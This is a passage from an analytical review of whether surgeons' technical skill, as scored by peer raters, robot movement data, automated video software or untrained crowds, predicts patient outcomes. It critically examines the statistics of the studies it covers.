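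Brajcich and colleagues repeated the analysis without deaths in the first 90 days to check whether surgical complications explained the difference in survival, but the difference hardly changed (0.35). According to The ASCO Post's *Study Reports Highly Skilled Surgeons Significantly Reduce Death From Colon Cancer*, Karl Bilimoria, the senior researcher, suggested that skilled surgeons may remove more lymph nodes. The top third removed an average of 23.9 nodes and the bottom third 20.3, but this difference was not significant after adjustment. The researchers also found no sign that the better-rated surgeons followed treatment guidelines more closely or recommended chemotherapy more often, so they have no good explanation for the very large difference in survival.

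The size of the effect is a reason to doubt it. Each additional 0.1 points of skill went with a 10% lower death rate. If that held across the full range of Illinois scores, from 2.8 to 4.6, the best surgeon's patients would die at about 0.15 times the rate of the worst surgeon's (0.9 multiplied by itself 18 times). In stage II cancer, which has not reached the lymph nodes, the death rate was 0.14 times as high for the top third by skill as for the bottom third, and 0.12 times as high for the middle third. Any plausible effect of how neatly a surgeon handles tissue would be much smaller. It is also unexpected that the middle third did as well as the top in stage II, since it did worse than the bottom overall.

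The study's small size is a reason to be cautious about its findings, although Bilimoria said it made them "even more impressive". Small studies with striking results tend to exaggerate the effect, as the Michigan bypass study probably did. The study was also not an independent test of the Illinois ratings, because the surgeons came from the same programme. The patients had surgery between 2012 and 2017, and the programme began recruiting in 2016, so many had their operations before their surgeon made the video. If each third had five surgeons, the top five did about 73 of the operations each and the bottom five about 20, so the ranking by skill was also roughly a ranking by volume.

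Differences were much smaller in a Japanese study of colon cancer surgery. *Does the Endoscopic Surgical Skill Qualification System improve patients' outcome* compared 49 patients of surgeons who had passed the national video exam with 49 matched patients of surgeons who had not. Certified surgeons were faster, taking 168 minutes compared with 199. Complications were similar, and 88.2% of the certified surgeons' patients were alive without recurrence after three years, compared with 86.6% of the other patients. With only 49 patients in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, but its results would be hard to reconcile with a threefold difference in the death rate. The uncertified surgeons worked in teams with organised training, so supervision may have compensated for some differences in skill.

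### The pooled estimates

Woods and colleagues pooled the evidence and report an odds ratio of 0.37 (0.21 to 0.66) for a composite of any poor outcome, in favour of higher skill. Their review covers seven studies, with 151 surgeons and 17,932 operations, but this estimate uses only six. It leaves out the Michigan sleeve study, in which surgeons with higher scores had slightly more complications overall. Including that study would probably have moved the estimate closer to 1.

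The six studies also measured different things. Three compared groups of surgeons or operations by score, including the Michigan bypass study. Another recorded leaks of pancreatic fluid after 133 robotic operations on the pancreas. One followed 46 patients of a single surgeon to see whether they had regained bladder control three months after prostate removal. A study of one surgeon can compare that surgeon's better and worse operations, but it cannot compare skill between surgeons.

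The sixth study looked at 61 stomach cancer operations by three surgeons. *Supporting laparoscopic general surgery training with digital technology* reports that the odds of a major complication were 6.49 times as high when the OSATS score was 29 or lower (confidence interval 1.6 to 26.39).

These results differ too much for their average to have a clear meaning. Based on the variation between studies that Woods and colleagues estimate, the true odds ratio in a new study could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 2. The pooled odds ratio of 0.37 is better evidence that some link exists on average than of how strong it would be in a particular operation.

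The estimate for bleeding has a different problem, which is that its interval (0.65 to 0.68) is implausibly narrow. The number of events limits how precise an odds ratio can be. To get an interval this narrow from ordinary sampling, the studies would need about 15,000 bleeds in each group of surgeons, or 30,000 in all, which is more than the number of operations in all seven studies.

The interval is narrow because of the pooling method, the Knapp-Hartung correction, and the near-perfect agreement between the two studies. The intervals for blocked bowels (0.33, 0.30 to 0.35) and medical complications (0.23, 0.19 to 0.27), each also from two studies, are narrow for the same reasons. All three differences could easily be due to chance, or be much larger or smaller than estimated.

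Most of the weight in the review comes from the Michigan bypass study, because it had the most patients, even though it had only 20 surgeons. Caresyntax, a surgical software company, sponsored the review and employs its first author.

### Counting the positive studies

*The Effect of Technical Performance on Patient Outcomes in Surgery* (2017), by Fecso and colleagues, counted studies instead of pooling them and found that better technical performance was related to better patient outcomes in 21 of 24. However, Balvardi (2021), in *Validity of video-based intraoperative self-assessment by surgical trainees*, notes that 20 of the 24 relied on indirect measures of performance, such as scans after surgery or the state of the specimen. If a study scores heart repairs from scans and finds that patients with good repairs live longer, it shows that good repairs matter, but not that anyone could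 have predicted the outcome by watching the surgeon.

Balvardi and colleagues' 2022 review, *The association between video-based assessment of intraoperative technical performance and patient outcomes*, included only studies that scored practising surgeons on video, and found 11. Better performance was associated with fewer complications in six of seven studies, fewer reoperations in three of four and fewer readmissions in one of four. Results after the first month were mixed. Five of the eight studies with short-term outcomes had a high risk of bias. Balvardi and colleagues judged the studies too different to pool, which seems a better decision than Woods and colleagues' choice to pool theirs.

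Even 11 is too high a count of independent tests, because the Illinois surgeons appear twice, once for complications and once for survival. Balvardi rates the Illinois complication study as having a low risk of bias, but the scale she used awards points for how researchers chose and compared the groups and how they recorded outcomes. It has no item that would penalise a study for basing a group's complication rate on 26 colectomies.

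Later reviews find the same pattern. *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* found 55 studies of 41 scoring tools. Only 12 of the studies compared scores with patient outcomes, and 11 of those found a positive association. For keyhole colon surgery, *How can surgical skills in laparoscopic colon surgery be objectively assessed?* found such comparisons for only two procedure-specific tools, the English and Illinois ones. *Measuring surgical performance*, a conference abstract from 2025, reports that GEARS scores correlate with better outcomes.

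So many positive results from such small studies are a little suspicious. If the true correlation between skill and complication rates were −0.5, a study of 17 surgeons would reach statistical significance only about half the time, so several studies should have found no significant link even if one exists. Some researchers may not have published their null results. Most of the studies also tested several outcomes, and reviewers often count a study as positive if any one outcome was significant. Woods and colleagues found no statistical sign of publication bias, but the test they used can rarely detect it with six or seven studies.

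## Can robot data and automated video scoring predict outcomes?

Most software that scores robotic surgery learns from surgeons' ratings of videos, so it will probably predict patient outcomes only about as well as those ratings do. Researchers have tested whether the ratings predict outcomes in a few robotic operations, with mixed results.

### Human ratings of robotic operations

Two of the studies in Woods and colleagues' review covered robotic operations, and both linked skill scores to outcomes. Goldenberg and colleagues (2017) found that scores for one surgeon's 46 prostate removals predicted which patients regained bladder control within three months. Hogg and colleagues (2016) found that ratings of pancreas operations predicted leaks of pancreatic fluid, even after adjustment for patient factors. Both studies compared each operation's rating with that patient's result, so difficult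 cases may explain part of the link, as in the rectal cancer study.

Wang, Wilder and colleagues (2024), in *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, compared surgeons instead. In a partial nephrectomy, the surgeon cuts out a kidney tumour and leaves the rest of the kidney. Michigan urologists sent in videos of their own operations, which the researchers cut into clips of six steps, such as clamping the blood supply and stitching the kidney closed. At least three peers scored each clip from 1 to 5 without knowing who was operating, using SPaN, a scale made for this operation, rather than GEARS. Ten surgeons had enough patients in the state's registry to analyse, with 569 patients between them. Their average scores ranged from 3.5 to 4.7.

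Patients whose surgeons scored one point higher were less likely to have tumour at the cut edge (by 8.2 percentage points), a hospital stay over three days (6.8), a readmission (5.7), an emergency visit (3.9) or heavy blood loss (2.6). But these surgeons were 9.4 percentage points more likely to clamp the kidney's blood supply for more than 30 minutes, which can damage the kidney. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because better surgeons get harder cases. They adjusted for a score of how awkwardly the tumour was placed, but 181 of the 569 patients had no such score.

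The confidence intervals are too narrow for a study of ten surgeons. The interval for tumour at the cut edge, for example, runs from 7.2 to 9.2 points. If the calculation had used one data point per surgeon, intervals this narrow would require correlations of about 0.95 to 0.99 between skill and each of the six outcomes, which is not believable. The intervals make more sense if the calculation counted every patient separately. The correlation for tumour at the cut edge would then be about 0.56, and with ten surgeons a correlation of that size has a confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.9. Higher-rated surgeons also did more of these operations, about 11 more a year for each extra point, so the ratings may partly reflect practice volume.

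### A null result in upper abdominal surgery

In *Manual Video-Based Skill Assessment Does Not Predict Postoperative Outcomes*, Favazza, Rubinov and colleagues (2026) expected fewer complications after operations with higher GEARS scores. They studied 164 robotic operations on the oesophagus, stomach, pancreas, liver and bile ducts at four US hospitals between 2015 and 2020. At least two trained surgeons scored short key segments of each video without knowing who was operating.

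Complications followed 51.8% of the operations, and 12.2% of patients had a serious one. The odds of a complication were 1.218 times as high for each extra GEARS point (confidence interval 0.807 to 1.836, P = 0.348). Higher scores therefore went with higher odds of a complication, but the data are consistent with an effect in either direction. None of the five GEARS domains predicted complications either. Operating time did, with an odds ratio of 1.007 per minute, or about 1.5 per hour.

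Favazza and colleagues name serious complications as their main endpoint, but their fit statistics match a model of complications of any kind. That category included emergency department visits and readmissions within 30 days, which depend on many things besides the surgeon's technique.

The scores also varied little. They averaged 19.9 on a scale from 5 to 25, with a standard deviation of 0.86, so about two-thirds of the operations probably scored between 19.0 and 20.8. Such a narrow range makes correlations smaller, an effect called restriction of range. Suppose GEARS scores correlated −0.2 with complications in a broad group of surgeons whose scores had a standard deviation of 2.5. With a standard deviation of 0.86, the correlation would shrink to about −0.07. A study of 164 patients would have about a three-in-four chance of detecting a correlation of −0.2, but only about a one-in-seven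 chance of detecting one of −0.07.

A narrow range of scores does not in itself bias an odds ratio per point, but it makes the estimate imprecise. At the lower end of Favazza's interval, an operation that scored five points higher would have about a third of the odds of a complication (0.807⁵ ≈ 0.34). That reduction is nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst quarters of Michigan's bypass surgeons, so the study does not rule out a strong benefit of skill.

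Random disagreement between raters biases the odds ratio towards 1, and the bias is larger when the true scores are close together. Favazza and colleagues had no figures on how well their raters agreed, so disagreement could account for much of the small spread in scores.

### Adjusting for operating time

Favazza's model also adjusted for operating time, although skill may prevent complications partly by shortening operations. Because the adjustment in effect compares operations that took equally long, it would remove any benefit of being faster from the estimate. GEARS includes an efficiency domain, so the adjustment also partly removes what the scale is meant to measure.

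Adjusting for operating time probably hid some of the benefit of skill, but there is little sign that it hid a large one, based on a rough estimate from the published figures. Scores and operating times had a correlation of −0.275, which means that an operation scoring one GEARS point higher took about 40 minutes less. At an odds ratio of 1.007 per minute, 40 fewer minutes would multiply the odds of a complication by about 0.76. Multiplying this by the adjusted odds ratio of 1.218 per GEARS point gives about 0.92, a small benefit.

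Leaving out operating time would cause a different problem. Time partly measures difficulty, because difficult operations take longer, so a model without it would attribute the effects of hard cases to the surgeon. The main model also has no term for the type of operation, so time may have partly accounted for differences between procedures, such as removing part of the pancreas and a simpler operation. A better analysis would adjust for difficulty using facts known before surgery, such as the planned operation and the tumour's size, and report the results with and without operating time.

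Scores were also bunched together in *Association of skill and errors with outcomes in robotic rectal cancer surgery* (Boal, Reali and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 30 operations in England, mostly by senior surgeons. The median score on a modified GEARS was 32 out of 35. Operations with higher scores had fewer errors, but the study reports no association between GEARS and complications. It does report one between major errors and complications (P = 0.031), based on only three major errors. Ten of the 30 patients had complications. If major errors made no difference, there would be about a 3% chance that all three patients with a major error were among those ten, so a single different result would have weakened the finding considerably.

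Boal's team took 181 hours to annotate the errors in 110 hours of video. Some researchers have tried replacing expert raters with cheaper, untrained crowds, while others have tried to do without raters.

### What a surgical robot records

A robot has to track the position of its instruments to move them, so it can record a surgeon's movements without extra sensors. Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci robot also records events such as moving the camera, applying electrical energy to cut or seal tissue, and pressing the clutch, a pedal that disconnects the hand controls while the surgeon moves them to a more comfortable position.

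The raw record does not show which part of the operation is under way, so trained annotators watch the video and mark when each step starts and stops. Researchers then match those times to the robot's data. In *Early learning curve changes in objective performance indicators during robotic cholecystectomy* (2025), Intuitive's annotators split gallbladder removals into seven steps, each with hundreds of metrics. *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators* (2026) uses path length, the total distance all the robot's arms travelled, and active time, the time the surgeon spent using the instruments. Intuitive's proprietary algorithms calculate these metrics, which makes them hard for outsiders to check.

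*Fundamental kinematic indicators predict surgical expertise and clinical outcomes in robot-assisted surgery* (Ueki, Hara and colleagues, 2026) describes its calculations in more detail. The researchers used the Hinotori, a Japanese robot that records the position of each hand control once a second, in millimetres along three axes. They analysed the part of 98 prostate removals at Kobe University Hospital in which the surgeon stitches the bladder to the urethra.

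If a hand moves 3 mm along one axis and 4 mm along another in one second, it has travelled 5 mm at 5 mm per second. Path length is the sum of these distances. Dwell time is the share of the time that the hand moves at less than 2 mm per second. Peak density is how often the speed reaches a local peak, and jerk measures how abruptly acceleration changes. Ueki and colleagues derived 25 such metrics and compared operations by proctors (surgeons certified to teach robotic urology) with operations by other surgeons.

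Many of the metrics mainly measure how long the task took. The proctors' left hands travelled about 45 metres and the other surgeons' about 63 metres, but at nearly the same speed, 16.5 and 15.4 mm per second. The distance was shorter because the proctors finished sooner, in 45.5 minutes compared with 67.8.

Proctors' movements were 44% smoother on Ueki and colleagues' "dimensionless jerk" measure, but this measure has the same problem. Its formula multiplies jerk by duration to the power 2.5 and divides by path length, so for a hand that keeps moving in the same way, the score grows with duration to the power 1.5. The other surgeons took 1.49 times as long, which alone would make their score about 1.8 times as high, almost exactly the difference in the study. Ueki and colleagues treat their jerk results as exploratory because they had only one reading a second, and measuring jerk reliably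 takes 30 to 60.

### From robot data to hospital stay and continence

Hung, Chen and colleagues (2018) were the first to use robot data from prostate removals to predict outcomes with machine learning. They trained three algorithms on 78 operations to predict whether a patient would stay in hospital for more than two days, using 25 metrics from each of eight steps. The best algorithm predicted this correctly for 88.5% of patients according to the review *Navigating Now and Next*, or 85% according to UroToday's report of a talk by Hung in 2021.

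Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many patients stayed longer. If 80% had gone home within two days, an algorithm that always predicted a short stay would have been right 80% of the time. Length of stay is also a weak measure of skill, since it depends on the hospital's discharge practices and on who can look after the patient at home. With about 200 metrics for 78 patients, a flexible algorithm can find patterns that exist only by chance.

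Hung's next model predicted how soon patients regained bladder control from even more data per patient. According to UroToday, it used 16 facts about each patient and 41 robot metrics for each of 12 steps, or 508 numbers per case, for 100 patients. *Role of Deep Learning in Prostate Cancer Management*, a review, reports 79 patients instead and a concordance index of 0.6. Given a pair of patients, the model correctly picked the one who recovered sooner about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. According to the review, all the data came from one institution.

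Newer work with robot data has not found much stronger links between surgical skill and patient outcomes. In Ueki's study, leaks occurred after 4 of the 68 operations by proctors and 1 of the 30 by other surgeons. Three months after surgery, 46% of the proctors' patients no longer needed pads, compared with 23% of the other surgeons' patients (P = 0.058). By six months, the rates were 59% and 53%.

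Ueki and colleagues report results for 14 movement metrics after adjusting for the time spent stitching. Two were weakly related to blood loss, with correlations of about 0.2 and P values of 0.046 and 0.044. With 14 tests, chance alone would produce at least one P value below 0.05 about half the time. The surgeon also causes much of the blood loss before the stitching begins, when nobody was measuring the movements. The word "predict" in the paper's title is therefore better supported for expertise than for outcomes.

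### How software scores a video

Robot data exist only for robotic operations, but any operation done through a camera can be scored from its video. Software scores video in two main ways.

One way to score surgical video automatically is to find the instruments and measure their movements. *Spatial-temporal attention for video-based assessment of intraoperative surgical skill* (Wan, Peven and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system by Lavanchy and colleagues that did this for gallbladder removal. A neural network trained on labelled images drew a box around each instrument in every frame, and a tracking algorithm followed the boxes through the video. The software turned the tracks into movement metrics similar to those from a surgical robot, and a regression model used the metrics to separate good from poor performance.

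In the other approach, the software learns for itself which features matter. Wan's own system scores capsulorhexis, the step in cataract surgery where the surgeon tears a round opening in the front of the lens capsule. A network already trained on everyday photographs turns each frame into a grid of numbers that describe shapes and textures in different parts of the picture. A second set of calculations weights each part of the grid, and Wan and colleagues trained it to put the most weight near the instrument tips. Another network combines the frames in order and estimates whether the surgeon is an expert or a novice. During training, the software repeatedly compares its estimate with an experienced surgeon's label and adjusts its calculations to reduce the error.

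The choice of video frames can affect the accuracy of automated scoring as much as the choice of network. In *SurgSkill-Bench*, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained software to predict OSATS ratings from 214 one-minute clips of simulated surgery. The networks used only 16 of the more than 3,000 frames in each clip. With evenly spaced frames, one network missed the experts' average rating by 0.51 points on a five-point scale. When the software picked frames that differed noticeably from the ones before, the error fell to 0.16.

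An error this small is suspicious because two expert raters often differ by more. Dang and colleagues kept each clip entirely in either the training set or the test set, but their records of who made each clip were incomplete, so the same trainee may appear in both sets. If so, the software could partly be recognising trainees instead of measuring skill.

### Ratings or outcomes as the target

Software fitted to human ratings learns to reproduce those ratings. Suppose its scores correlate 0.8 with peer ratings, and the ratings correlate −0.5 with complication rates. If the software captures nothing about complications beyond what the ratings capture, its scores will correlate only −0.4 with complication rates. A close match with the ratings is therefore evidence that the software can replace the raters, but it doesn't show that either can predict patient outcomes.

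Fitting software directly to outcomes avoids this limit, but the resulting model may not measure skill. Nakamura, Sumitomo and colleagues (2023), in *Combination of deep learning and ensemble machine learning using intraoperative video images*, used three snapshots from the video of each of 101 prostate removals to predict whether patients would regain bladder control. Such snapshots show the patient's anatomy as well as the surgeon's work. The same team had already predicted continence with about 70% accuracy from pelvic scans, which contain no information about the operation. A model like this could be useful for advising patients, but using it to grade surgeons would be unfair. Outcomes are also noisier than ratings, so software needs many more operations to learn from them.

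In *Capturing relationships between suturing sub-skills to improve automatic suturing assessment*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained software on human ratings. Surgeons from five institutions stitched on a virtual reality simulator, and the software rated six parts of each stitch, such as the angle of the needle and how smoothly the surgeon drove it through tissue. The researchers then compared the software's scores with whether the same surgeons' prostate patients had regained bladder control after three months.

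The software's scores and the human ratings predicted continence equally well, each with an AUC of 0.68. This means that a patient who had regained continence received a higher prediction than one who had not about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions also used the patient's age, weight, prostate size and PSA, a blood marker for prostate disease, so the AUC does not show how well the skill scores predict continence on their own.

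The individual scores give more reason for doubt. Patients recovered faster if the software had given their surgeon a better score for repositioning the needle (rate ratio 1.87) or for turning the wrist as the needle came out (1.89), but more slowly if the surgeon had a better score for driving the needle smoothly (0.54, confidence interval 0.33 to 0.87). Cui and colleagues count the smoothness result among the software's significant associations with recovery, even though better scores should go with faster recovery. The software agreed with human raters more closely on smoothness than on any other part of the stitch.

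### New surgeons and new hospitals

Automated scores are useful in practice only if they work for surgeons and hospitals that contributed no training data. The table shows what recent studies fitted their software to and how widely they tested it.

| Study | Data | Fitted to | Compared with patient outcomes? | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Simulator video and movement data | Human ratings | Yes, continence | Each of five institutions in turn |
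| Wan and colleagues | Video of one step of cataract surgery | Human ratings | No | A separate dataset |
| Ueki and colleagues | Robot data from prostate removal | Proctor certification | Yes, with weak links | New surgeons at the same hospital |
| Dang and colleagues | Simulator video | Human ratings | No | New clips |
| Rezaei and colleagues | Video of robotic practice tasks and of cataract surgery | Skill categories | No | New surgeons, for the practice tasks |

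Ueki and colleagues' software distinguished proctors from other surgeons with an AUC of 0.89 when they divided operations at random between training and testing. When they instead held back all of a surgeon's operations for testing, the AUC of the full 25-metric model fell to 0.57, slightly better than chance. The model had apparently learned to recognise individual surgeons' habits.

Simpler models did better on new surgeons. A model with only three metrics reached 0.79 or 0.84, depending on the method, and one with only the peak density of the left hand reached 0.87. However, these metrics had already stood out among the 25 in the same 16 surgeons, so their accuracy would probably be lower in a new group. Also, one surgeon did 16 of the 30 operations by non-proctors.

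Li, AbuHasan and colleagues (2025), in *Objective performance indicators during robotic Roux-en-Y gastric bypass*, tested whether robot metrics could distinguish experienced surgeons from trainees in 31 operations. The study included only two experienced surgeons, so any habit they shared could look like a sign of expertise.

Cui's test across institutions was more demanding. The researchers trained the software on data from four institutions and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each institution had been the test site. The average AUC for matching human ratings was 0.70, ranging from 0.59 for needle angle to 0.86 for smoothness. The software agreed only modestly with human raters at a new institution, yet it predicted continence as well as the human ratings did. This is easier to explain if most of the prediction came from the facts about the patient than if it came from the ratings.

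Accuracy can be much higher on practice tasks. Rezaei, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *Video-based Surgical Skill Assessment*, classified skill correctly 96.9% of the time on JIGSAWS, a public dataset of surgeons stitching, tying knots and passing needles with a robot. But the dataset is small, with 39 attempts at stitching, for example. The same method classified 89.2% of cataract videos correctly, and Rezaei and colleagues call generalisation across procedures and hospitals an open problem.

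Small test sets can make results look better than they are. *Advancing Genitourinary Cancer Surgery* (2026) describes a video system called VAST that matched expert GEARS scores with 83% accuracy when it tracked one instrument, 92% with two, and 100% with a further measure of movement. Those percentages are consistent with 10, 11 and 12 correct out of 12, so each increase may come from one more correctly scored video.

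Few developers have tested their software outside the setting where they built it. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastrointestinal Surgery* (2025) found 37 studies of automated skill assessment and training, of which only about five used video of real operations and three had any external or multicentre validation. Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* that most surgical video datasets come from a few academic centres in rich countries. Lighting, camera angles, instruments and techniques vary between hospitals, and software trained on one centre's videos may score these variations as differences in skill. Mascagni and colleagues want prospective studies at many hospitals that measure patient outcomes as well as technical accuracy.

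## Can untrained crowds rate surgical skill as well as experts?

Experts spend long hours rating video. Software is one way to avoid this, and another is paying many people without medical training to rate short clips and averaging their ratings. Researchers at the University of Washington developed this second method and called it Crowd-Sourced Assessment of Technical Skills, or C-SATS, which later became the name of a company.

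*Crowd-Sourced Assessment of Technical Skills* (Holst, Kowalewski and colleagues, 2015) describes a typical study. Twelve surgeons, from novices to robotic faculty, each used a robot to stitch a live pig's bladder closed. Fifty workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, then scored each surgeon's video on the five domains of GEARS, for $0.75 per rating.

Workers needed at least 100 completed tasks on the site and an approval rating above 95%. They also had to pick the more skilled of two surgeons shown side by side moving blocks, and correctly answer an attention-check question. The researchers excluded 113 of the 600 responses because the worker failed one of these checks, which left about 40 ratings per video.

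### What averaging can and cannot fix

Individual workers disagree widely. In Holst's data, ratings of the same video had a standard deviation of about 4 points on a scale from 5 to 25, so one worker's rating could be 8 points from the crowd's average. The standard error of that average shrinks with the square root of the number of raters. With 40 raters, it is 4 ÷ √40, or 0.63, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.2 points either side of the average. With 160 raters, the interval would extend about 0.6 points either side.

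Averaging cancels only the errors that differ from rater to rater. If every worker gives 3 points too many, the average will be 3 points too high whether there are 40 workers or 4,000. Holst's crowd scored all 12 videos higher than the surgeons did, by an average of 3.7 points.

The gap between the crowd's scores and the surgeon raters' scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.5 points. It was largest for the worst performance, which the surgeon raters scored 9.0 and the crowd 15.5. A constant gap would not change the ranking of surgeons, but errors that raters share can change it if they vary between videos. For example, laypeople might overrate surgeons who work fast. If such errors had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the typical error of a 40-rater average would be √(1.5² + 0.63²), or 1.6 points, and adding raters could not reduce it below 1.5.

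### The first comparisons with surgeons

In the founding study, by Chen and colleagues in 2014, 500 crowd workers and ten expert surgeons gave a single surgeon equivalent scores, according to Contemporary OB/GYN. Rating one surgeon is not enough to show whether a crowd can tell good operating from bad. Paid workers on Mechanical Turk returned their ratings in 24 hours, compared with 24 days for the surgeons and 25 days for unpaid Facebook users.

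Later studies tested more surgeons. In *Crowd-sourced assessment of technical skill*, White, Kowalewski and colleagues had crowds and three experts rate 49 surgeons on practice tasks. Agreement, measured by Cronbach's alpha, was 0.84 for moving objects on a pegboard and 0.92 for suturing. Cronbach's alpha measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together and ignores any constant gap between them. In *Crowd-Sourced Assessment of Technical Skills for Validation of Basic Laparoscopic Urologic Skills* (2016), crowd ratings, faculty ratings and measures of instrument movement together supported only two of the four tasks as tests of skill.

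Two studies then used video of operations on patients. Powers, Boonjindasup and colleagues, in *Crowdsourcing Assessment of Surgeon Dissection of Renal Artery and Vein*, showed raters ten-minute clips of surgeons exposing the kidney's blood vessels. Ghani, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring to Improve*, used clips of robotic prostate removals by practising surgeons in Michigan.

| Study | Videos | Raters | Correlation between crowd and surgeons | Time for the crowd | Time for the surgeons |
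|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holst and colleagues | 12 bladder repairs in pigs | 50 workers and 7 surgeons per video | 0.95 | 4.5 hours | 14 days |
| Powers and colleagues | 14 clips from 5 surgeons | About 39 workers and 3 surgeons per video | 0.82 | 11.5 hours | 13 days |
| Ghani and colleagues | 76 clips from 12 surgeons | 680 workers and 25 surgeons in all | 0.78 | 38 hours | 15 days |

Using a crowd saves less money than time. Powers and colleagues compare paying three surgeons $75 to $126 to review a ten-minute video with paying one crowd worker $0.50 to $1, but 39 workers would cost about $20 to $39.

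The surgeons in Powers' study agreed poorly with one another (0.38), even though two of the original five had failed a test of their rating and dropped out. If 0.38 is the reliability of a single surgeon's rating, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.65, and even a perfect measure of skill should correlate only about 0.8 (√0.65) with that average. The crowd's correlation of 0.82 is therefore about as high as could be expected, though with 14 clips the confidence interval runs from about 0.51 to 0.94. The surgeons' poor agreement also means that they were not necessarily right where they disagreed with the crowd.

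### Surgeons of similar skill

Holst and colleagues warned that the surgeons in their study differed enough in skill for laypeople to see it easily, and that telling similar surgeons apart might take an expert. Their data give some support for this. Among the eight videos that the expert surgeons rated highest, the correlation between the crowd's and the experts' average ratings is about 0.80 (confidence interval about 0.2 to 0.96), compared with 0.95 across all the videos.

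The Michigan prostate surgeons were a harder test because all of them were already in practice. Peers gave them average GEARS scores from 15.8 to 21.7, while the crowd's averages ranged only from 19.2 to 20.9. Each surgeon had about 250 crowd ratings, so the confidence interval around each average would be about half a point either side if raters' errors were independent. That is too much uncertainty to rank all twelve surgeons when their scores span only 1.7 points. The crowd and the peers did consistently agree on the order of the lower-scoring surgeons, so a crowd might help identify surgeons whom experts should look at more closely.

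For *Evaluating the evaluators* (2025), Laverty, Chesnut and colleagues sent the C-SATS company 70 videos of robotic gallbladder removals and hernia repairs by 48 surgeons. Its raters gave residents and fellows average scores of 20.21 for gallbladder removal and 20.45 for hernia repair, almost the same as the 20.25 and 20.46 they gave practising surgeons.

Scores correlated with the number of operations a surgeon had done (0.65 for gallbladders and 0.54 for hernias), but the correlation came mostly from experienced surgeons and disappeared among those with fewer than 50 cases. The standard deviation of all scores was under 0.5, so even a real difference would be too small to base a pass mark on. Laverty and colleagues did not have experts rate the same videos. The residents were in their last two years of training, chose which videos to send and operated about as fast as the practising surgeons,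 so some of them may have been as good.

### Complex operations and anatomy

Reviews of crowd rating have been favourable. *Crowdsourcing in health and medical research* found that crowds did well compared with experts in 16 of 17 studies, but rated the evidence for a correlation between their scores as low quality. *Crowdsourced assessment of surgical skills* (2022) concluded that crowds can be accurate in live surgery as well as on simulators, although six of the 32 studies it reviewed found a questionable correlation or none. Many of the studies used simple exercises, and crowds have done worse on operations that require more understanding of anatomy.

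In *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy*, Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues (2023) compared crowd and expert ratings of keyhole removal of the oesophagus, one of the most complex keyhole operations. They cut videos of eight operations into 64 clips, and about 31 crowd workers and two specialist surgeons scored each clip on GOALS without its autonomy item. Agreement between the crowd and the specialists was 0.18, where 1 is perfect. The specialists' scores ranged from 7.5 to 19.5 and the crowd's only from 12.8 to 15.6, because workers tended to rate a clip as average when the specialists thought it very good or very bad. As in Michigan, the two groups agreed about the bottom of the ranking, but only on the single worst operation.

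The specialists also scored the full videos on a scale made for this operation. Those scores correlated 0.76 with their own GOALS scores and 0.19 with the crowd's. The same two specialists gave both scores for each operation, which inflates the 0.76 correlation. With only two specialists rating each clip, some of the disagreement with the crowd may also come from random error in the specialists' scores.

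For *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, Olsen, Konge and colleagues (2023) recruited 149 unpaid Danish volunteers to rate 45 videos of simulated prostate removal. The volunteers could tell novices from experienced prostate surgeons in only one of the three parts of the operation, whereas two trained surgeons could tell them apart on total scores. When asked after each video whether they would trust the surgeon to operate on them, the volunteers said yes for 49% of the novices' videos and 52% of the experienced surgeons'.

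The volunteers' agreement with one another was low, at 0.29. But if that is the reliability of one volunteer, the average of the roughly 33 who rated each video would have a reliability of about 0.93. The averages would then be stable but still mostly unrelated to experience, as expected if the volunteers shared a mistaken idea of what good surgery looks like. Unlike Holst's workers, the volunteers did not have to pass a screening question, and the study had only five surgeons at each level.

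Laypeople can judge some anatomy if the question is specific enough. Deal, Stefanidis and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of crowd-sourced assessment of the critical view of safety*, gave crowd workers a tutorial on checking for a step meant to prevent bile duct injury in gallbladder removal. Before cutting the gallbladder's duct or artery, the surgeon should clear away enough tissue to see that these are the only two structures entering the gallbladder. The crowd's ratings of this step in 40 clips correlated 0.89 with those of five experts. Deal's team had picked ten clips from each quarter of technical skill, and this wide range probably raised the correlation.

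In the same clips, a general skill score was a poor guide to safety. Both the crowd and the experts gave 16 videos high GOALS scores, but only 2 of those videos (12.5%) showed a satisfactory view before the surgeon cut. Even if the crowd had matched the experts perfectly on GOALS, neither group's scores would have identified the other 14.

### Crowd scores and patient outcomes

Agreement with experts is not evidence that crowd or software scores predict patient outcomes. Only a direct comparison with outcomes can provide that evidence, and few researchers have made one for crowd scores.

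The Michigan urologists presented the largest comparison at a conference. UroToday's *Technical Skill Assessment of Surgeons Performing Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy* (2017) reports that 285 crowd workers gave 867 ratings to clips of 29 surgeons joining the bladder to the urethra. The researchers used registry data on 2,256 patients to compare the eight surgeons in the top quartile with the seven in the bottom quartile. After risk adjustment, the top group's patients were less likely to need their urinary catheter replaced or to return to hospital, but no less likely to lose a lot of blood.

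This pattern makes sense because a poor join can leak and cause catheter problems, while much of the bleeding happens before the surgeon starts the join. But UroToday doesn't report odds ratios, so the size of the difference is unclear. The comparison also includes only 15 surgeons, so one or two could account for much of the difference, as in the Michigan bypass study.

*Feasibility of expert and crowd-sourced review of intraoperative video for quality improvement* used videos of surgeons joining the ureters, the tubes from the kidneys, to a piece of bowel after removing the bladder. It compared joins that later narrowed with the join on the other side in the same patient, so the patient's age and general health could not explain a difference. Neither the crowd's GEARS scores (P = 0.62) nor the opinions of five high-volume surgeons were associated with narrowing. The study had 2,142 crowd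 workers but only 18 videos, ten of narrowed joins and eight of others. With that sample, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large.

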